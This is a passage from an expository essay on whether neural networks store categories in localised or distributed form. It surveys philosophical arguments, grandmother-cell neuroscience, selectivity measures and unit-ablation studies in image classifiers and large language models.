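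This works because if you multiply any two of the codes number by number, the products add up to zero. The codes in Network A overlap much more, since "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share the whole animal half. Its hidden units also do more than add, so deleting one proposition from Network A would probably disturb others.

Ramsey answered Forster and Saidel in the same year. His main criticism was that no feature of their model is truly both causally discrete and distributed. In the four-weight example, the weights are distributed, but only a pattern of changes across all of them can be deleted separately. The disagreement is then largely about what counts as part of the network. If such a pattern counts, q is both distributed and discrete, but if only units and connections count, Ramsey's criticism holds.

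Egan thought the original argument failed whether or not anyone could build such a network. Its premise is that no identifiable substructure represents a given proposition, and its conclusion is that the representation of that proposition has no effects. The conclusion follows only if a representation must be a discrete structure to cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument for this. She also doubted that a state that is discrete at one level of description must be discrete at the level below. Molecular geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as one thing with one distinct effect. The gene causes the disease even though its chemical structure may have no special significance in biochemistry.

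Andy Clark, a philosopher who welcomed connectionism, tried to identify the active belief without looking for a responsible part. On his proposal, which Stich describes in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. Stich replied with a counterexample in which Inspector Clouseau uses his belief about the train to reach a conclusion. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train then did not cause his conclusion, even though he used it.

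Single-unit ablation fails in the copy network for the same reason. Removing several units together would reveal the network's redundancy, but we could not use such a test to find out which of his beliefs Clouseau used that day.

Stich himself came to doubt that eliminativism was either true or false. If many of our common-sense claims about beliefs are wrong, we might conclude either that beliefs do not exist or that they differ from what we thought, and he no longer believed that any theory of reference could settle which. This doubt concerns the word "belief", so it does not affect the observation that Network A classified "Cats have legs" correctly.

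### Shortcuts and heaps of skills

A more practical reason to deny that a distributed network has learned a category is that the network might rely only on shortcuts, cues that happen to accompany the category in the training data. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that could distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Similarly, a network might recognise cats by combining hundreds of cues such as sofas, carpets and cushions, and it would do well on any test that used photographs from the same source.

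Network A may have used a shortcut of its own. In the codes that Ramsey and colleagues published, those for fur, paws and legs each contain four 1s and the one for fleas contains six, while those for scales, fins and gills each contain two. A network could classify all sixteen training propositions correctly by the rule that fish have the attributes with two 1s and dogs and cats have the others. The same rule gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". Nothing shows that Network A used this rule, but its correct answers to those two propositions do not rule it out. An experimenter could find out more by giving every attribute's code the same number of 1s and training the network again.

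Shortcuts cast doubt on a network's competence, but they have little to do with whether its encoding is distributed. A single unit that responded only to snow would be a localised shortcut. Whether the encoding is localised or distributed, the network should be tested on inputs where the shortcut would give the wrong answer, such as huskies on grass and cats in the snow.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Engineers routinely take a network trained on one task, adjust it slightly for another and get excellent results with little new data. Freiesleben argues that this would not work if the network had learned only accidental features of its first data set. But noise too faint for people to see can change a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". Freiesleben favours Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 explanation that networks rely partly on features that predict well in ordinary pictures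 but that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters. Such a network has learned a category that matches ours on most photographs but differs elsewhere. The philosopher Florian Boge prefers to say that networks learn only proxies for concepts, which can stand in for them in certain contexts.

A network's separate ways of recognising a category need not be shortcuts. One part might recognise Persians, another tabbies and a third cats seen from behind, with nothing in common except the answer "cat". The philosopher Martin Davies held that grasping a concept means having a common mechanism behind its various uses. Clark disagreed in *Associative Engines*, which Stich (1994) reviewed in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*. According to Clark, having a concept is an overall skill, and the skills that make it up may have nothing in common apart from our interest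 in them.

A purely behavioural view seems too permissive, because it would credit a robot with concepts even if the robot only looked up its reactions in an enormous table. To exclude such cases, Clark added that anyone who grasps a concept must be able to judge that they have misapplied it, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich objected that his cat could not meet the first requirement, although his family would insist that it has beliefs. He also thought that philosophers should do empirical work to find out what ordinary people mean by such words, rather than announcing what they mean.

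Ordinary classifiers cannot work like the robot. The digit network has 13,002 adjustable numbers. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images of the size it takes. Nearly all of these are noise, but there are still far too many recognisable digits among them for a list. When the network classifies new handwriting correctly, it must be using some regularity, however untidy.

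### Information, use and misrepresentation

Even if all this is right, the word "learned" may not explain anything. If nothing in the network stands for cats, saying that it answers "cat" because it has learned the category may only repeat that it answers "cat". In his review, Stich reported Ramsey's suspicion that talk of representation adds nothing of substance to connectionist theories. Stich also asked when in training the networks that Clark admired begin to represent a pattern, whether they do so by degrees, and when, if ever, they misrepresent one.

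*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. A vehicle can be a single unit or a pattern across many units. A network in which no subset of units is responsible for cats may therefore still have a vehicle that represents them.

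Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three criteria for deciding whether a vehicle represents a property in a given task:

- Information: the vehicle carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the vehicle can get the property wrong.

Their example is a task with two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces. The system must answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. A simple procedure calculates B₁, which is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they differ, and B₂, which is the same for the faces. It answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Suppose the shapes differ and both faces are smiling. Then B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1, and the answer is "no". B₂ carries information about whether the faces match, and the answer depends on it.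 If an experimenter forces B₂ to 0, it wrongly indicates that the faces differ, and the procedure wrongly answers "yes". B₂ therefore meets all three criteria. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a task of this kind, no set of units functioned as B₂, but weighted combinations of units did.

The voting network also meets the criteria. Its vehicle is the tally of all 101 votes. The tally carries information about whether the picture shows a cat, the readout uses it, and it is wrong on about 2% of pictures. So a network can represent cats in this sense even when no small subset of its units is responsible for doing so. Under these criteria, saying that the network has learned the category also helps explain its behaviour. We can say that it called a fox a cat because the tally came out too high, and we can predict that lowering the tally would have corrected the answer.

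Misrepresentation is the hardest of the three to establish. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, we want to say that the state represents a dog and so misrepresents the horse. But if a state represents whatever triggers it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and there was no error. Correlation alone cannot establish which reading is correct.

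Some theories hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In animals, that function comes from evolution. Landau and Keren point to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who allows functions to come from learning as well, which would cover a trained network. If training raised the tally for pictures labelled "cat" and lowered it for pictures labelled "fox", then a rise in the tally for a fox counts as an error. But if every cat in the training set sat on a sofa, the labels would fit "cat" and "cat on a sofa" equally well, so training would not determine which one the network represents.

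### How much freedom to allow

If any pattern can be a vehicle, it becomes too easy to find one. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues about networks that solve a task, are large enough and meet a few other mild conditions. If the translation between such a network's activations and an algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, the network counts as implementing every algorithm for that task. By that standard, one could find a vehicle for "the faces match" in a network that solved the task in a completely different way.

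Geiger and colleagues accept such a translation as a minimal form of implementation because it lets an experimenter control the network. But they deny that it always gives a good explanation. We also want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried. A child might pass the test with shapes and faces and also be able to tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she really compares the two relations, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the original test did not measure the general ability, and whatever corresponds to B₂ in her represents sameness only within a limited range.

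The same test applies to vehicles in networks. If researchers identify a vehicle on a narrow set of inputs, it should play the same role on other inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which locating such vehicles helped to predict how models would perform on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. Identifying a vehicle that supports this kind of prediction does more than redescribe answers we already have.

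A network may meet these standards only partly. Williams and colleagues quote the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who proposed four requirements for a language model's internal states to count as beliefs and held that a state can satisfy them to different degrees. Learning a category could also be a matter of degree. A network whose tally tracks cats in daylight, at night and in drawings has learned the category better than one whose tally works only for daylight photographs.

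### Networks that agree on answers but differ inside

Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and training on a few more or fewer propositions would produce indefinitely many others that do. Ramsey and colleagues also argued that these networks have nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe, so the networks that "believe" dogs have fur form only a "chaotically disjunctive set". Common sense, by contrast, treats the people who believe it as a genuine psychological kind. If the argument also applies to the category "cat", networks described as having learned it share nothing except their answers.

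Comparing weights exaggerates how different the networks are. If we swap two hidden units in Network A along with their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. Four hidden units can be arranged in 24 ways, so at least 24 lists of weights produce the same calculation. Egan's gene example suggests another reply, that a kind can be useful at one level of description even if it looks arbitrary at the level below. In his 1994 answer to Forster and Saidel, Ramsey was more inclined to agree with them on this point and revised the original claim.

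Researchers can measure whether networks that share a competence also share an internal structure. One method is to check whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, whatever units they use to do it. Landau and Keren discuss a 2024 paper in which Huh and colleagues found that this alignment increases as models become larger and better, even between models with different designs and between models of images and models of text. Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that larger models also offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When they corrected for this, many of the alignment effects disappeared, though more modest, local similarities remained. The networks are therefore a less chaotic set than Ramsey and colleagues supposed, but the shared structure may be limited. Alignment also doesn't show what the networks represent, since two networks that had learned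 to detect sofas instead of cats could be perfectly aligned.

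## Evidence from recording which units respond

The simplest experiment on a trained network is to run labelled inputs through it and record the activation of every unit. If a unit's activation rises whenever the input shows a cat and stays low otherwise, that unit carries information about cats. Neuroscientists do something similar with electrodes and brain scanners, and psychologists have argued for decades about how to interpret the recordings. Recording leaves the network undisturbed, so it avoids the choice of replacement value that complicates ablation, but it shows only that a unit's activity is correlated with a category.

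### An index of selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience that measures how strongly a unit prefers one class. They averaged each unit's activation over the test images of each class and then computed:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all other classes. The hidden units in their networks could not have negative activations, so the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average for every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class.

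Suppose a unit in a ten-class image classifier has a mean activation of 4 for cats, 2 for dogs and 0.25 for each of the other eight classes. The nine classes other than cats average (2 + 8 × 0.25)/9 = 0.44, so the unit's class selectivity index is (4 − 0.44)/(4 + 0.44) = 0.8. A second unit averages 4 for cats, 4 for dogs and 0 for everything else. Its nine classes other than cats also average 0.44, so it also scores 0.8, even though its mean activation does not distinguish cats from dogs. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a unit is specific to one class.

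A low selectivity score can also be misleading. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would score low, so they repeated their analysis with mutual information. When they trained networks with batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, selectivity fell but mutual information rose.

The three imaginary networks show that a unit's index has little to do with whether the network needs the unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Each unit in the copy network then scores 1, although the network can do without it. Each unit in the parity network is on for half the cats and half the other pictures, so it scores 0, but removing it makes the network fail. A voting unit is on for 60% of cats and 40% of other pictures, so it scores 0.2.

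### Grandmother cells and Jennifer Aniston

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that fires only when its owner perceives one particular person or thing. According to Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed such neurons in 1967 as "gnostic units", and Jerome Lettvin coined the popular name two years later. Lettvin told a comic story about a neurosurgeon who cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing the several thousand cells that respond only to her. The theory likewise allows several cells to represent the same grandmother, any one of which could be enough to signal her presence.

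The most famous candidates come from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They worked with eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response. They recorded 993 units, each of which was either one neuron or a cluster of neurons that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and they responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average. Fifty-one of the 132 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing.

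One unit in the hippocampus fired about five times for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and was nearly silent for most other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. In a third recording, a cluster of neurons fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. Such responses are hard to explain by any visual feature that the pictures share.

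But eight of the 51 cells responded to two different individuals or objects. The Aniston unit did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, and *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a later recording of a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey, for her written and spoken name and, less strongly, for Whoopi Goldberg. Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found neurons that code for only one thing. They had tried only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, and finding an effective one so quickly suggested that each cell responds to several.

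A rough calculation supports them. Plaut and McClelland cite an estimate that a neuron in this part of the brain responds to between 0.2% and 1% of distinct stimuli. If the figure is 0.5% and an experimenter shows 90 unrelated things, a neuron has a 64% chance (0.995⁹⁰) of responding to none of them and a 29% chance of responding to exactly one. About four in five of the neurons that respond at all will therefore respond to exactly one thing, even though each would respond to 100 things out of 20,000.

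The small number of pictures also makes it hard to interpret a unit's failure to respond. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 also responded to the written name of what it showed. Any of the unresponsive units might also have responded to a picture if the experimenters had shown its preferred concept.

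### What a selective cell is evidence for

In 2009, Bowers used such recordings to defend localist theories, in which each familiar word, face or object has its own dedicated units. His criterion, as Plaut and McClelland quote it, is whether a neuron "codes for more than one thing", not how many things it responds to. The "blue" unit in the reading model, for example, stands for one word even though it becomes partly active for "blur". By the same reasoning, a cell can stand for Oprah Winfrey even if it also responds weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

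Bowers also thinks critics often test the wrong claim. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he insists that the theory concerns familiar items and that nobody ever proposed individual neurons for novel faces or thoughts. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same complaint about the experimental literature in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. If they are right, a neuron's broad response to strangers' faces is weak evidence about how the brain identifies a grandmother.

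Plaut and McClelland accept the recordings but argue that they cannot establish that a neuron responds to only one thing, because that would require testing it on everything. One of their examples is a 1992 study by Young and Yamane, who recorded 850 neurons while showing 27 faces and found one neuron that responded strongly to one face and weakly to another. That neuron may have responded to some feature that only one face in the set had. It is also unclear what the other 849 neurons were doing. If they code for faces outside the set, as a localist would naturally say, then the selective neuron might respond to some of those faces too.

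They also argue that a code can be distributed without every unit responding to a great many things. In their terms, sparsity is the fraction of neurons that a given thing activates, and perplexity is how unrelated the things are that activate a given neuron. A code can be distributed at almost any combination of the two. They cite a 2008 estimate by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that each familiar thing activates about two in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus. Since the region has about a billion neurons, two million would help represent Jennifer Aniston, and each of them would respond to between 50 and 150 other things or people. This code is very sparse, but it still fits the 1986 definition of a distributed representation.

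Plaut and McClelland also raise an objection about what counts as one thing. People can recognise a slice of toast they have never seen before. If all toast shares one unit, that unit cannot distinguish buttered toast from dry. If every slice a person has ever eaten has its own unit, then recognising a new slice depends on many of those units together, and the knowledge is distributed. The objection has less force for an image classifier, because its designer fixes the list of categories. A unit devoted to cats would be a localised encoding of that category even if it could not distinguish Persians from tabbies.

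At least in the medial temporal lobe, the recordings are evidence against a dense code, in which most neurons respond to most things. They do not distinguish between dedicated cells and a sparse distributed code, because under both accounts one face would activate many neurons and a neuron would sometimes respond to more than one face.

### Information outside the most responsive region

Another approach is to ignore the strongest responses and test whether the category can still be identified from the rest. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. The scanner measured blood oxygenation, an indirect sign of neural activity, in blocks of tissue about 3.5 mm across. The researchers split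 each person's data in half and checked, for example, whether the response pattern for chairs in one half was more like the pattern for chairs in the other half than the pattern for shoes. Across all pairs of categories, this comparison identified the correct category 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For each pair, they then discarded every block of tissue that responded most strongly to either of the two categories, and accuracy fell only to 94%. Even using only the small region that responded most strongly to faces, they could identify what the person was looking at with 83% accuracy, and did better than chance for every category except shoes. Haxby and colleagues concluded that the representations are widely distributed and overlapping, and that weak responses are an integral part of them.

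Like a probe, the method used by Haxby and colleagues cannot show whether the brain uses the weaker responses. They acknowledged that they could not explain how brain damage sometimes impairs the recognition of faces in particular. The blocks of tissue they measured are also far larger than neurons, so a block that responds only weakly to cats might still contain a few cells that respond to nothing else. Cowell and Cottrell give another reason for caution in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*. They trained a model network on six categories of photographs from an earlier scanning study and analysed its activations as if they were brain data. The same network reproduced both the 2001 results of Haxby and colleagues and those of a 2002 study by Spiridon and Kanwisher that had seemed to contradict them.

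Recordings of individual neurons now cover most of a mouse's brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pools data from 12 laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium. The laboratories inserted 699 probes into 139 mice and covered 279 brain areas. During the recordings, a patterned patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to move the patch to the centre. The probes picked up 621,733 units, and 75,708 of these passed strict tests for being single neurons.

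In the first tenth of a second, about 0.5% of neurons responded differently to a patch on the left than to one on the right. Even in visual cortex the share did not exceed about 10%, perhaps partly because many neurons there respond to other parts of the visual field. About 4% of neurons tracked which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel. Activity in nearly every region differed depending on whether the mouse had just received water or a burst of noise, although much of that difference may have come from licking. The brain thus encodes some variables in far more places than others, and whether knowledge is localised or distributed in an artificial network may also depend on the category.

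These percentages depend on a control that studies of artificial networks also need. The mice turned the wheel correctly on 81% of trials, so a neuron that tracked only the animal's choice would also appear to track the patch. Meshulam and colleagues therefore compared trials that differed in only one variable. In an image classifier, the same control would distinguish a unit that responds to cats from one that responds to the sofas they sit on.

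### Matching units to concepts

Researchers have also searched image classifiers for units that correspond to recognisable things. One early method, activation maximisation, adjusts an image until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, and a person then judges what the image resembles. Freiesleben objects that the result depends on the starting image and on random choices made during the process. For one unit, three runs produced images in which people could see cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees.

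Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaced that judgement with a score. It requires a set of pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts, textures and other concepts. For each filter in the network, the researchers find the area of the picture where its activation is highest and compare that area with the outline:

overlap score = area that both cover / area that either covers

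Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a concept when its score reached a threshold of 0.04. If the outline of an aeroplane and the unit's active area each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77 pixels to reach that threshold, since 77/1,923 = 0.04.

Freiesleben finds this threshold surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues did not explain it. He also criticises the scores of their best examples, which were at most 0.30. That criticism is somewhat harsh, because when two areas of equal size score 0.30, their overlap covers 46% of each. A unit that reliably responded only to the tails of aeroplanes would also score low for "airplane". But the low threshold makes it difficult to say what a match means. In ResNet, the network with the most interpretable units, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts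 matched any unit, although as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

When Bau and colleagues replaced individual units with arbitrary mixtures of units, the match with human concepts became worse, which favours individual units. Freiesleben accepts that the alignment is not random, but his main objection is that network dissection tests only coactivation, the first of his two conditions for representing a concept. The 37 units might be near-copies of one another, detect different parts of an aeroplane, or each contribute slightly to many categories, and the overlap score cannot distinguish these cases.

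A more recent tool, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), separately measures two properties that the overlap score combines. A unit's saliency for a concept is the mutual information between its activation and the concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its selectivity is that saliency divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the concepts in the study. Knauer and colleagues applied both measures to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, while it predicted outcomes such as death or admission for hospital emergency patients. The concepts were diagnoses at three levels of detail, from broad ones such as circulatory disease to specific ones such as heart failure.

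Fewer than 1% of the units were significantly salient and selective for any diagnosis. One, in the first layer, responded to a group of fluid and electrolyte disorders but much less to the closely related diagnosis of volume depletion. Another, near the end of the network, responded to circulatory diseases as a group. The percentage is low partly because testing so many pairs of units and diagnoses required a strict correction for chance findings. The network's task was also to predict outcomes, which did not particularly require a separate unit for each diagnosis.

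Selectivity in this sense depends heavily on the list of concepts, as Knauer and colleagues note. Suppose a unit has a saliency of 0.2 for heart failure and 0.05 for each of four other diagnoses. Its selectivity for heart failure is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the researchers add 16 more diagnoses with a saliency of 0.05 each, the selectivity drops to 0.2/1.2 = 0.17, although the network has not changed.

### Cells that respond but may do nothing

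Thomas and French accept that grandmother cells probably exist but doubt that they matter. To illustrate, they imagine a machine that measures a customer's weight, cholesterol and so on, then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. An extra output learns in the same way as the others but only controls a lamp, which turns red for pie and green for salad. The lamp tracks every decision, but removing the bulb would not change which meal the customer gets.

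Thomas and French describe three ways in which grandmother cells might be wired. The cells might have no influence on behaviour. They might be a bottleneck through which almost all information about the grandmother must pass, so losing them would make her unrecognisable. Or they might influence behaviour alongside a large distributed population that can manage without them, which Thomas and French think most likely. The first arrangement is less plausible in an artificial network, because gradient descent adjusts a unit's incoming weights only to the extent that the unit affects the output. But a unit whose work other units duplicate would be just as dispensable, and recording its activity would not reveal this.

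Thomas and French's main evidence is a 2002 analysis of 219 neurons in monkeys that had learned to tell pictures of trees from other pictures. A computer program used the neurons' activity to work out whether a monkey had seen a tree, with 83% accuracy. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category did not significantly change the accuracy, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both categories, and more strongly to one, made it much worse. Thomas and French suggest that the 57 neurons each responded to too few pictures to cover a whole category between them.

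This is weaker evidence than the researchers take it to be. They removed the neurons from the analysis, not from the monkey, so the result is about what the program needed. Also, none of the selective neurons responded to every tree, so they were already poor candidates for grandmother cells for "tree".

Thomas and French also know of no patient who has lost the ability to recognise one person and nothing else. Strokes usually destroy too much tissue to produce such a precise loss, but Thomas and French argue that early Alzheimer's disease should sometimes produce one, since neurons with similar preferences tend to lie close together. Experiments that interfere with units directly give stronger grounds for doubt. Meshulam and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers silenced regions that recordings had linked to a decision and sometimes saw little change in behaviour. Morcos and colleagues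 likewise found that a unit's selectivity in image classifiers was a poor predictor of how much the network's performance depended on it.

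## Evidence from removing or activating units

Removing a unit, or ablation, shows whether the network needs it to recognise a category, and measuring performance on other categories tests whether the unit is selective. The reverse experiment activates the unit when the category is absent and checks whether the network answers as if it were present. This is a weaker test of sufficiency than switching off every other unit, because the rest of the network still runs and may do most of the processing that turns the unit's activity into an answer.

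### Image classifiers in 2018

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units are important in image classifiers for handwritten digits, for photographs in ten classes and for photographs in a thousand classes. They set one unit at a time to zero, or one whole filter in the photograph classifiers, and measured how much the network's errors on test images increased. They chose zero because setting units to their average values did more damage in the ten-class photograph classifiers. Li and Janson later found the opposite in GPT-2.

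Removing more selective units did not consistently do more damage, as it should have if the networks relied mainly on those units. In the digit classifier, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. In the ten-class networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage, though almost all of that relationship came from the early layers. In the thousand-class network, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing others.

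The same team also compared networks that had learned with networks that had memorised. They shuffled some of the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "ship". A network can fit such labels only by memorising individual images. All the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on their training images, but when the researchers removed units in random order, that accuracy fell sooner in the networks that had memorised. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removal of more units than the five that did worst. Across 192 networks with different training settings, the correlation between robustness to ablation and accuracy on new images was 0.914.

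Morcos and colleagues suggested that a list of exceptions takes up more of a network's capacity than a general rule does, so a random ablation is more likely to remove something the network uses. In these experiments, the networks that performed best on new examples depended least on any few units, so resistance to ablation should not be taken as a sign that a network has failed to learn its categories.

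Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at every step, may not entirely prevent a network from depending on a few units. A memorising network could withstand dropout by copying its information to just enough other units. The digit classifiers behaved as this idea predicts. Those trained on shuffled labels with dropout lost little accuracy until the researchers had removed about the same fraction of units as dropout had switched off during training, and then their accuracy fell quickly.

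*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) challenged the finding about selectivity on the grounds that overall accuracy can hide the loss of a class. A network with 365 classes could lose one completely and its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27 percentage points. The study therefore measured accuracy for each class separately in two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on a thousand kinds of object or 365 kinds of scene. One filter in the AlexNet trained on scenes responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the filters in the last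 convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

Picking the worst of 365 classes for every filter will turn up some large losses by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of many filters, and the losses were less concentrated on particular classes. They also found that selectivity predicted the largest loss on a single class, though it again did not predict the loss in overall accuracy.

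Zhou and colleagues then searched for the most damaging groups by repeatedly removing whichever filter most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups of the same size made almost no difference. How much a class depended on a few filters varied with training. When they applied dropout to the layer containing these filters, individual filters there mattered much less to any one class, and filters in the layer before it mattered more.

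The two papers are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out. Together they show that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for finding a responsible subset in a network with hundreds of classes, because a selective unit can matter a great deal to only a few of them. This objection is weaker for the ten-class results, where losing a whole class would have lowered overall accuracy by up to ten points. Zhou and colleagues also did not establish that any class has a responsible subset. Their filter detected beds rather than bedrooms, so it seems to be a localised encoding of beds and a small part of a distributed encoding of several kinds of room. Their search for damaging groups of filters measured only the loss on the chosen class, so the results don't show how well ten such filters would recognise that class by themselves or how much the other classes depend on them.

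Morcos later broadened his criticism in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). He and Leavitt argued that striking pictures of what activates a unit encourage people to assume that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task. They wanted researchers to turn such intuitions into hypotheses specific enough for an experiment to refute.

### Separate units for separate skills

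Current language models have hundreds of thousands or millions of units in their feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately. Ablating the units one at a time would take far too long, so Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used an approximation called attribution patching in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They applied it to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 46 tasks: eight on language, twenty on formal reasoning such as arithmetic and computer code, nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning.

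Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical inputs with different right answers. If Ali has just won a competition, for example, the model should say that he feels joyful, and if he has just lost it, sad. The researchers scored every unit on such pairs:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the unit's activation. A unit therefore scores high only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the preference is sensitive to it. For each task, Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of units, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

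The overlap between two tasks is the number of units on both of their lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since the lists are equally long, two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top units, and two tasks from different domains share about 6%. Random lists would share only about 0.1%, so even arithmetic and social reasoning share more top units than chance would produce.

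Han and colleagues then ablated the top units for one task. While the model worked on a second task, they replaced those units' activations with the ones the units would have had on the alternative input. Accuracy on the second task fell by 25.9 points if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points if they did not. The contrast was sharpest for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4 points within the domain and by less than 0.5 outside it. For social reasoning, the losses were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

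The tasks in a domain also resemble each other in wording, which might explain why they rely on the same units. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that could do the language tasks but failed at the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from one another. Measures of prompt similarity also reproduced the four domains much less well than unit overlap did.

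These results are good evidence of specialisation, but they say less about compactness. Low overlap shows that the strongest units differ from domain to domain, not that those units do all the work. Han and colleagues varied the length of the lists in one model, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Share of units replaced | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
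| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 2.6 |

As larger sets of units were removed, the losses within the domain and elsewhere both kept growing. If a compact set carried each domain, the loss within the domain would soon have reached its maximum while the loss elsewhere stayed near zero. Removing the smallest sets had the most selective effect but caused only a partial loss, while removing the largest caused a severe loss but also did a lot of damage elsewhere. This suggests a core of specialised units surrounded by many progressively less specialised ones, with no obvious boundary.

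Even the partial losses depend on a severe kind of ablation, in which the activations from the alternative input both withhold information and push the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used averages instead in the same model, the loss fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points within formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. They also left out the case in which the units and the test come from the same task, since an effect there would be unsurprising. The 25.9 points therefore measure how much tasks in a domain depend on each other's top units, not how much any one task depends on its own.

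A domain such as language is also much broader than a category such as cats. The result fits the separate modules that Hinton and colleagues expected in 1986. Han and colleagues think such modules may arise because they prevent simultaneous computations from interfering with each other and prevent learning about one domain from overwriting knowledge of another.

### Few units, widely placed

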